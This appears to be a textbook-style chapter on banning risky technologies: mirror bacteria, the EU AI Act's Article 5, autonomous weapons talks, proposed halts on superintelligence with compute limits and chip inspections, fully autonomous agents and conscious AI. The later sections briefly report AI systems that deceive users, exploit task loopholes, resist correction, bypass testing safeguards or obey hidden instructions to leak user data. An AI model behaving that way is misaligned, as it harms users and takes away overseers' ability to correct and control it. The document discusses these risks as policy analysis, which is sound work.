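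The new US policy on high-risk pathogen research mentions mirror organisms in only one footnote, and it covers a great deal of ordinary medical research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove both too lenient and too strict. The suspensions show how much useful work a government can interrupt when it describes a danger too broadly, but they are not an argument against a narrow rule on mirror bacteria.

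In September 2026 no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, and scientists still disagreed about whether it was too early for one. The Straits Times reports that there is no binding global ban either.

### Acting without recorded victims

An early ban has to rely on predictions, and some predictions are much better supported than others. Experts on blinding lasers knew what a beam does to a retina, so they were uncertain only about whether armies would buy and use the weapons. In 1974, scientists did not know whether genetically altered bacteria would be dangerous, but they could find out safely in small steps. Researchers can test individual mirror molecules, but they can't observe how a whole mirror bacterium behaves in a body or a forest without first creating one.

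Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a RAND report, explains that waiting for better evidence may not work because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

Whether to ban mirror bacteria depends heavily on the predicted chance that they escape. As a rough calculation, suppose they would save drug companies 10 billion dollars, and their escape would do 100 trillion dollars of damage, about as much as the world produces in a year. The expected damage is greater than the benefit if the chance of escape is above 1 in 10,000. Nobody can say whether the true chance is 1 in 1,000, which would justify a ban, or 1 in 100,000, which on these numbers would not. Good substitutes make the decision easier because they reduce the benefit. If they reduced it to 100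 million dollars, a chance above 1 in a million would justify a ban.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria explained each step by which the harm would occur and supported several of them with experiments. Other scientists can therefore check each step for errors. Adamala and colleagues invite them to do so and suggest studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which does not require building a mirror organism. If immune systems turned out to respond strongly, the case for a ban would be weaker.

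It is less clear what evidence would be enough to end a moratorium. The objection to mirror life would no longer apply if "compelling evidence" showed that it was not extraordinarily dangerous, but tests on separate molecules may never settle how a living bacterium would behave. The proposed moratorium could therefore become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Its success would also be hard to demonstrate. Papp and Oremus could compare American towns with and without bag rules, but if nobody ever makes a mirror bacterium, there will be no similar comparison to show what harm the moratorium prevented.

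## Prohibiting particular uses of AI

Unlike mirror bacteria, AI systems that recognise faces, imitate voices and guide drones already exist, and many people rely on them. Governments that object to some of the results have mostly tried to ban particular uses. The European Union banned several in Article 5 of its AI Act. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent more than a decade discussing rules for weapons that select and attack targets without a further human decision.

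### Article 5 of the AI Act

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of it sets conditions for selling and using AI, but Article 5 bans a short list of practices.

| Prohibited practice | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm | A chatbot imitates a relative's voice to talk someone out of his savings |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm | A talking toy dares children to try dangerous stunts |
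| Social scoring that leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | A council refuses a family housing because of the parents' social media posts |
| Predicting from profiling or personality alone that someone will commit a crime | Police software flags a man as a likely burglar because of his nationality and debts |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | A company copies millions of photographs from the internet so that customers can search for a face |
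| Inferring emotions at work or in education | A call centre monitors whether its staff sound angry |
| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexuality | A camera system guesses which passers-by are gay |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Cameras check everyone crossing a square against a list of petty offenders |
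| Generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | An app turns a photograph of a classmate into a fake nude |

The ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026 because lawmakers only added it that year. The other bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum is 700 million euros. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

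Lawmakers made exceptions to several of the bans. An employer may still use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use software to help them assess a suspect if the assessment is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) points out that the Act also leaves out software that predicts where crimes will happen and software that guesses people's gender identity.

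### What the Act leaves legal

Police may use live facial recognition only to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, officers may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The ban covers only live identification, so police who search recorded footage after a crime have to meet looser conditions.

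The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, unless the developer tests the product in real-world conditions.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions only in workplaces and education. A laboratory may still train a system to infer emotions from voices, publish the method and keep improving it, and a company may sell that system to a film studio that wants to know how audiences react. The company breaks Article 5 if it sells the system in the European Union for monitoring employees, but not if it sells it to an employer elsewhere. The protocol on blinding lasers, by contrast, forbids transfers to anyone. Article 5 also bans only police use of live facial recognition, so companies may still sell the software.

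The Act therefore forbids certain sales and uses but leaves the underlying AI capabilities legal. This preserves their harmless uses, which a ban on development would remove. However, it also means the cameras and software will be ready if a government later widens the exceptions.

### Enforcement and vague terms

National authorities enforce Article 5 and have been able to impose fines since 2 August 2025. Many governments missed the deadline to appoint these authorities, which fell on the same day, and no authority had announced a fine under the article by the end of 2025.

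In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority used older privacy law to fine Clearview AI, an American company, 30.5 million euros for building a face database from photographs on the internet, one of the practices on the list. Clearview has no office in the European Union and called the decision unenforceable. A ban on scraping will be similarly hard to enforce against foreign companies with no European customers or assets.

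Critics also say that some of the Act's terms are too vague to apply. For example, it does not define "manipulative". Suppose an app offers lonely people an AI companion that, whenever a user tries to end a conversation, says it will be sad. One user spends so many nights talking to it that he loses his job. To fine the company, an authority would have to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive, that it seriously impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, that he would otherwise have decided differently, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. The company could answer that human salespeople also appeal to feelings, and that ordinary lawful advertising is acceptable under the Act's preamble.

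Courts often work with vague words. Nobody can list every way to be negligent, but judges have given the word a fairly clear meaning through many cases. Article 5 does not have such a body of cases yet, so a cautious company may drop a harmless product for fear of a huge fine, while a less scrupulous one may sell a harmful product in the hope that nobody can prove the harm. European inspectors have an easier job with single-use plastics, since a plastic fork is simple to recognise.

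### AI that cannot do what its sellers claim

Campaigners won the ban on emotion recognition partly by arguing that it does not work. The first draft of the Act, from 2021, only required companies to tell people that a system was reading their emotions. Civil society groups replied that this rule would make a practice with little scientific basis look legitimate. Many of these systems assume that everyone shows each emotion with the same facial expression, a theory that psychologists have repeatedly challenged. For example, someone who scowls may be angry or just concentrating.

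Sharma uses the name "Impossible AI" for systems that claim to do something no AI could do. The Israeli company Faception, for instance, claims it can tell from a photograph of someone's face whether that person is a terrorist. Critics reply that "criminality" is not a human trait, so software cannot detect it in a face. Sexual orientation is real, but they deny that anyone can read it from a person's features.

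If these systems cannot work, the case for refusing them is simple. People usually have to weigh a technology's harms against its benefits, but a system that cannot work benefits only whoever sells it. Similar reasoning supports the rule against selling medicines that do not work.

Showing that no system could ever do a task is harder than showing that current systems do it badly. A raised voice is some evidence of anger, so emotion recognition may be unreliable without being impossible. The Brookings Institution recommended banning it in American federal law enforcement but thought further research might be valuable.

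Even a fairly accurate system may not do what its buyers need. Suppose 10 of a million air passengers are terrorists, and software detects all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those it flags is a terrorist. A seller could truthfully call the software 99% accurate, but a flag would give airport police almost no reason to arrest anyone.

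People who would object to an employer using AI to read workers' feelings, even accurately, need reasons besides its error rate. An objection based on errors would no longer apply if engineers fixed them, just as a safety objection to editing embryos would no longer apply if the procedure became safe.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also includes the protocol on blinding lasers. The *Rolling Text* (2025) from the convention's group of government experts (CCW GGE on LAWS) defines them as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

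For example, an officer might send a drone to patrol a valley and attack anything that looks like a tank. An hour later it finds one and fires. The officer described the kind of target in advance, but nobody approved that particular strike, so the drone fits the definition. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone whose pilot watches a screen and decides when to fire is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

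It is difficult to tell how widely armies use autonomous weapons. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) cites a 2021 UN report suggesting that they may have been used in combat for the first time in Libya. The report describes drones hunting down retreating forces and names the Kargu-2, a model able to attack without a data link to its operator. But a drone that can attack on its own may also have a pilot, and the report does not make clear whether a pilot controlled the attack. Campaigners say that armies have since tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. According to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), humans remain in control for now, though often from very far away.

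### Human dignity

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told KPBS that letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies is "a moral red line that we cannot cross", and that better technology would not change this. On this view, a person is entitled to have another human being consider whether to kill him, even if he is an enemy soldier who may be killed under the laws of war. A machine that matches him to a target profile treats him as a pattern in sensor data.

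Sceptics reply that war already involves much impersonal killing. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away knows nothing about the people in it, and they are no better off because a human fired the gun. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a person at least decided to attack that trench at that moment, and could have decided not to.

The dignity argument does not depend on how often machines make mistakes, so better technology would not weaken it. But if autonomous weapons killed 10 civilians in a campaign where soldiers would have killed 20, someone who rejects the weapons on grounds of dignity must accept 10 more deaths. Some people would accept that, as some refuse to torture a prisoner even to save lives, but it is much harder to defend to the families of those 10 people.

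### Responsibility

Autonomous weapons can make it hard to hold anyone accountable for killing a civilian. A court can punish a soldier who murders a civilian, but as Hinds says, "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." The people behind the weapon each have some excuse, since the programmer did not choose the target, the manufacturer sold a product that passed its tests, and the commander may not have been able to foresee the attack.

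Hinds also says that under existing law the commander remains responsible for making sure that force is lawful. This suggests that courts could partly solve the problem by punishing commanders who send out a weapon without knowing what it will attack. That decision is already wrong when they make it, much like letting a dangerous dog loose in a park, and courts could punish it without proof that the commander intended any particular death.

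The solution works only if commanders can predict how a weapon will behave. Responsibility is therefore a strong reason to ban unpredictable weapons, but a weaker reason to ban thoroughly tested weapons used within narrow limits.

### Indiscriminate harm and the comparison with soldiers

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Like landmines, autonomous weapons may fail to do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking these rules (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). A man walking towards a checkpoint with his hands half raised may be surrendering, confused or about to throw a grenade. Soldiers misjudge such cases too,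 but they can shout a question or wait a moment.

Autonomous weapons can repeat a mistake, such as taking a farmer for a fighter, on a larger scale than a soldier can, because a fault in a program affects every weapon that runs it. Whittlestone and Clarke say there is a strong case for classing swarms of armed autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction. They also fear that automated forces could escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene, and compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms caused a trillion-dollar fall in share prices in about 36 minutes.

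Some roboticists, notably Ronald Arkin, reply that autonomous weapons might eventually make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. A machine does not panic, get tired or take revenge. It can also hold fire in doubtful cases, because losing a machine is better than losing a soldier. If such weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

This is an empirical claim, and armies have not published the battlefield data needed to test it. Comparing the machine with an unaided soldier also overstates its advantage, because an army could give the same software to a human operator and let it block attacks but not start them. Suppose the operator would wrongly approve 10% of civilian targets, the software would wrongly approve 5%, and their errors are independent. If a strike needs approval from both, 0.5% of those civilians would be attacked. Real errors would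 overlap, since smoke obscures the view of both people and cameras, but two checks would still usually prevent more wrongful attacks than one.

Armies have a serious reason to do without a human operator. The operator needs a data link to the drone, which the enemy can jam, and reacts slowly, which matters when a missile is seconds away. The case for letting machines decide is therefore strongest when the target is a missile or other military hardware, and weakest when the target is a person.

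A lower error rate may also not reduce total harm. If 1,000 attacks by soldiers each have a 10% chance of killing a civilian, about 100 will. If autonomous weapons halve that chance but are so cheap that an army carries out 3,000 attacks, about 150 will.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Human Rights Watch, one of the groups that began the landmine campaign, also helped to found the campaign against autonomous weapons, as it says in its *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting* (2023). Like the landmine campaign, the new campaign, Stop Killer Robots, united many organisations behind a demand for a treaty. At first it wanted a pre-emptive ban on all fully autonomous weapons, as its *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* shows. At that time 28 states supported prohibition.

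The campaign now wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Under this proposal, a ship's crew could keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, so armed forces would give up much less than under a complete ban.

The government experts were working on a text with a similar structure. According to the Red Cross, their draft of July 2026 would have:

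- banned weapons whose effects soldiers cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require;
- required human judgement and control over the remaining weapons, with specific measures to achieve it;
- required realistic testing and weapons that behave predictably, reliably and in ways people can trace and explain.

The draft did not ban weapons that target people. The Red Cross proposed adding a ban on developing or using any autonomous weapon triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording taken almost directly from the landmine treaty. It also wanted to allow autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. An army might lawfully attack a civilian bus that is carrying troops, but by the time an autonomous weapon finds the bus, the troops may have got off and schoolchildren got on. Earlier drafts contained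 this limit on targets, but negotiators removed it.

The proposed ban covers development as well as use, unlike the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act. Inspectors would struggle to enforce the ban on development, because engineers can build much of an autonomous weapon from ordinary cameras, drones and image-recognition software. Turning a drone that suggests targets into one that attacks them may require only a software change.

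### The talks in Geneva

Most governments say they want binding rules. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 states were ready by August 2026. The main military powers are less willing.

- Russia opposes binding rules and has used procedural objections to slow the talks.
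- The United States prefers optional guidelines. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.
- China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defines them so narrowly that a ban might cover few real weapons.
- Israel opposes binding rules, and the advocacy group Lex International also counts India among the main opponents, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*.
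- Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules as well, European diplomats told Politico. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chairman told a United Nations preparatory meeting. They reached consensus by leaving open whether the rules would be binding. Supporters of a treaty hoped that a review conference in Geneva, the first in five years, would order negotiations on one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed this.

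The conference began on 16 November. The convention's 128 members still decide by consensus, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia prevented formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued talks informally to get around the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. In the final hours, several supporters of a treaty softened their demands because they feared getting nothing.

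On 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise. Governments will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, but the decision does not commit them to binding rules. The experts will report back in 2028. The conference's Swiss chairman, Julien Thoeni, called the decision a significant achievement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of AI, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

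Both descriptions are fair. Governments that had argued for years about what an autonomous weapon is now have an agreed text to work from, and two years is less than the five the Americans wanted. But drones are developing quickly, and another conference that works by consensus can fail in the same way in 2028.

Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, as Canada and its allies did over landmines. Around 100 countries favour binding rules, so such a treaty could attract many members, but it would probably not bind Russia, the United States or Israel, which are among the countries most likely to build the weapons.

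## Proposals not to develop certain AI capabilities

Some researchers and campaigners think that banning particular uses is not enough for three possible kinds of AI: superintelligence, agents that no human controls, and machines that can suffer. They want nobody to build these, at least for now.

That is a demand for prohibition. Many other people, including the heads of some AI companies, instead want pacing, in which developers approach the same capabilities more slowly and test more along the way. A company that accepts pacing can still intend to build superintelligence, which a prohibition would rule out.

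### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be done safely and controllably, and there was "strong public buy-in". According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among them and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 71,000 people have signed.

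The signatories are asking for a moratorium, although they call it a "prohibition", because the halt would end once both conditions were met. The public support condition matters because scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe while most people still did not want it, perhaps because they feared losing their jobs. But the statement does not name anyone to decide when the conditions are met, so a government that wanted to resume development could cite a favorable poll and a panel of scientists it had chosen.

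### Limits on computing power

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty that shows what such a halt might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do before it is trained, so the draft limits something that inspectors can measure, the number of calculations that developers use to train a system.

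| Calculations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Forbidden, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception |
| More than 10^23, to train an existing model further | Forbidden |

A developer planning a training run in the middle range would have to submit its code and data and use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run before it began. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

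The upper limit of 10^24 (a trillion trillion) calculations is lower than some companies had already used. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about four times that many. People could keep using existing models above the limit, but nobody could train new ones.

MIRI's researchers chose a low limit partly because training methods keep improving, so a fixed limit would soon allow much more capable systems. They cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. Over four years that is a factor of 81, so a level of ability that now takes 10^24 calculations would take about 1.2 × 10^22.

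For this reason, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Research on applications such as drug discovery could continue, as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. MIRI's researchers admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to stop progress when better methods and more computing power both drive it.

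### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would start with AI chips, and governments would have 120 days to move every large group of them into declared facilities. A group would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Sixteen such chips would need about a week to do 10^22 calculations and two years to do 10^24, so hobbyists could keep small clusters without being able to do much forbidden training.

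New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

Inspectors at a data centre would have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does. A centre with slow connections could therefore answer users' questions but not train a large model.

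Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also hold that outsiders can verify and audit limits on the development of advanced AI. But MIRI's own estimates show that finding every chip would be hard. Intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but MIRI's researchers are unsure about one with 1,000. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden chips could perform 10^24 calculations in about 12 days. That would break the rule without necessarily creating anything dangerous, since dozens of existing models were trained with more. A ban on having more than a certain number of chips is therefore most useful against projects that need a huge number of them.

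Research is harder to monitor than chips. The draft proposes interviews with scientists, rewards for whistleblowers and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of many of them. A few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers could still escape notice.

### Countries that stay outside

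MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A treaty that bound only willing countries would therefore fail.

The draft puts pressure on non-member countries to join. Members could not sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines without special permission, which the technical body would normally refuse. A company in a non-member country could still rent monitored chips in a member country. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means, which could include sabotage or military strikes.

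A serious objection is that this would let a group of countries use force against one that never accepted their rules. MIRI's researchers could reply that the non-member would be endangering everyone else without their consent. The strength of that reply depends on the evidence of danger, which the United States and China would judge as the first members of the treaty's governing council. Each could veto the council's decisions. The draft's suggested conditions for ending the halt include a scientific consensus on safety but not public support, which the October statement requires.

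### The argument for not building superintelligence

The case for a halt has four premises.

1. Superintelligence would risk catastrophic and irreversible harm.
2. No known method makes that risk acceptable.
3. Whoever builds it imposes the risk on people who have not consented.
4. People can have most of the benefits of AI without it.

If all four premises are true, nobody should build superintelligence for now. The conclusion is temporary because researchers might find a method that makes the second one false.

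#### The danger and how near it is

Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training. They do not write its goals directly, and they cannot read them from the numbers. A system that had the wrong goals and planned much better than people might prevent anyone from correcting it, which would leave humanity no second attempt. In a 2023 opinion survey that MIRI cites, 38% of researchers estimated at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

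Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. They can argue that if superintelligence is many decades away, a ban now would give up benefits to prevent an imaginary harm.

One reply is that nobody knows how soon AI will be able to automate AI research. MIRI cites experts whose median forecasts for this range from 2028 to 2033. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He has a commercial interest in making AI sound powerful, but also in not alarming governments.

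A better reply is that if the sceptics are right, a ban on superintelligence alone would do almost no harm, because nobody could have built it soon anyway. This defends the October statement but not MIRI's draft, which would stop companies from training ordinary new chatbots from the day it took effect. Supporters of the draft therefore need to show that the danger is fairly close.

#### Developers' confidence in safety work

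AI companies employ researchers to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people want. Some of these researchers expect AI to do much of this work itself, so that safety improves as fast as capability. They can also argue that engineers learn to make a technology safe by building it, as they did with aeroplanes, and that halting development would leave them with nothing to study.

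MIRI's researchers reply that the companies' current systems still deceive users, exploit loopholes in their tasks and give forbidden answers to people who phrase a request cleverly. An AI that is not yet trustworthy is a poor choice for checking whether a more powerful one can be trusted. The comparison with aeroplanes also fails, because engineers could study a crash and build a better aeroplane.

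But the developers are right that safety research needs models to study. A halt would be easier to defend if it let researchers study existing models freely, and MIRI's draft would allow larger training runs for safety tests. Not all developers claim that the risk is small. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Someone who believes that figure and builds anyway must think that holding back would be worse.

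#### Consent

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticizes companies for pursuing this technology without broad public consent. The obvious objection is that people rarely consent to new technologies one by one. They elect governments, which could stop AI companies but mostly have not, and hundreds of millions of people choose to use the companies' products.

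Using a chatbot is weak evidence of consent to superintelligence, just as buying electricity is weak evidence of consent to a nuclear power station next door. Voters in one country also can't consent for people in another. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Campaigners chose the questions, which may have skewed the exact figures, but the gap is very large.

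People dying of diseases that AI might cure have not consented to a prohibition either, so appealing to consent can't settle the matter until someone compares what each side stands to lose.

#### Lives lost through delay

Supporters of a halt say specialised AI tools can provide most of what people want from AI. A program that finds new antibiotics, for example, does not need to be better than humans at diplomacy. Optimists answer that superintelligence might do far more than such tools, perhaps curing most diseases within a few years, and that every year of delay leads to avoidable deaths.

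About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to 60 million more deaths. But if researchers used the ten years to reduce the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5%, the halt would save an expected 400 million lives (5% of the world's 8 billion people), so waiting is clearly better on these numbers.

But if superintelligence would prevent every death, the same halt would let 600 million people die, more than it would save. The halt would also be a mistake if researchers learned little during it. Someone who expects superintelligence to end death and cares only about people alive today can therefore consistently want to hurry. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent them from living, while a ten-year delay would not.

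The premise about benefits is plausible for the medicines and inventions that people can already foresee. It is least certain for benefits that only superintelligence could bring, but there is also the least evidence for those benefits.

#### Competition between states

Governments may accept all four premises and still refuse to stop, because they fear that a rival will go ahead. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a non-binding pledge on military AI, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" (Asia Financial, *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*), since each government wants limits but not stricter ones than its adversaries accept.

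In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether superintelligence creates one depends on how dangerous it is to the winner. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000, compared with 0 if nobody races. If its rival holds back and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, racing alone is worth:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 95 − 50 = +45

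The government will race. At a 10% chance, the result is 90 − 100, or −10, so the government does better to hold back as long as its rival does. If it thinks the rival is racing anyway, it may race too, because the danger exists either way and it would rather win than lose.

Two governments that both fear superintelligence need a way to check on each other, and inspections could provide one. But inspections would not help if either government thought the risk was small. MIRI's researchers wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025. Before the two countries' presidents met in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to expect the two leaders to agree to a slowdown, but not to rule it out.

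### Fully autonomous agents

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal, such as booking a trip, by planning and taking steps without a person directing each one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by how much the AI model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises an email |
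| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | It sends a complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what input | It searches a calendar for a free hour |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | It compares flights and books one |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own program to do a job |

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, find that risks to people grow as users hand over more control to AI agents. Mistakes build on one another. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Criminals can also use hidden instructions to make an agent send them its user's private data. An agent that can write and run any code might override the controls people use to stop it.

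They accept that autonomy has benefits. An agent guiding a blind person through a busy station, for example, would be more helpful if it needed fewer instructions. But they argue that semi-autonomous agents, which leave some control with people, offer a better balance of benefit and risk. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

It is difficult to define which agents should not be developed. Programmers already use agents that write and run code every day, so banning all of them would ban a popular product. Mitchell and colleagues object more narrowly to systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that can run code only inside a sealed test environment would therefore be acceptable, while the same agent with free access to the internet might not be. On this reading, the proposal restricts an agent's permissions as much as its capabilities.

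That makes it easier to accept but also easier to evade, since an impatient user can remove a constraint in seconds. The constraints may also fail. Twenty-two political leaders said in a joint statement that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

Human control over an AI agent can be illusory, because someone who has to approve 500 actions a day will soon approve them without reading. It would probably work better to require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money, but the agent's designers would have to foresee which actions those are.

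### Conscious AI

*Artificial Suffering* (2021), by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, proposes a moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Metzinger is worried about harm to AI systems rather than harm caused by them. A conscious system would have experiences, and some of them might be painful.

Metzinger's main reason for caution is that someone who creates one suffering program can copy it millions of times. If a company runs 10 million copies of a program that has a 1% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of sufferers is 100,000, although the actual number would probably be either zero or 10 million. The victims could not consent to being created, and people might not recognise their pain.

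Scientists disagree about what causes consciousness, which makes the ban hard to apply. On some theories, any system that processes information in the right way could be conscious, so much ordinary AI research might carry a known risk of creating consciousness. On others, only living things can be conscious, so the ban would prevent nothing. A regulator would have to choose a theory or ban everything that would be risky under any serious theory.

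Later recommendations have mostly been milder. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), would allow researchers to develop conscious AI if the work would help people understand and prevent its suffering and the researchers took effective steps to limit the harm. Butlin and Lappas also recommend proceeding in stages and consulting outside experts. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), ask companies to acknowledge the problem, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and prepare policies for treating them well.

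These proposals would slow research, while Metzinger's is a moratorium. Slowing research could let researchers learn how to detect suffering, but they might cause suffering in the process. A ban on deliberately creating conscious AI would have little effect on most commercial uses, because customers who want a system to do their accounts, for example, don't need it to have feelings.

### What a limit on a capability costs

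Most AI capabilities are dual-use, so limiting one prevents good uses as well as bad ones. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell gave an early account of this problem, which they called the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023).

One of their examples is software that predicts whether a chemical is poisonous. Drug companies need it to avoid harming patients. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had set such a system to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 potentially deadly molecules, including known nerve agents.

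Suppose 10,000 chemists use such a program for medicine and 10 people want it for murder. If governments forbid anyone to build it, they stop all 10 but take it from all 10,000 chemists. If they instead require users to prove who they are, they might stop eight of the 10 and inconvenience 500 of the chemists. The identity check is better if the two people it misses could kill only a few people, but a ban might be worth the loss of the program if either could kill a million.

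Anderljung and Hazell conclude that limits on capabilities make sense when other measures are not enough, the possible harm is great, and there is a targeted way to intervene. The limits they consider include milder measures than a ban on development, such as controlling who can use a model, filtering its answers or making them traceable.

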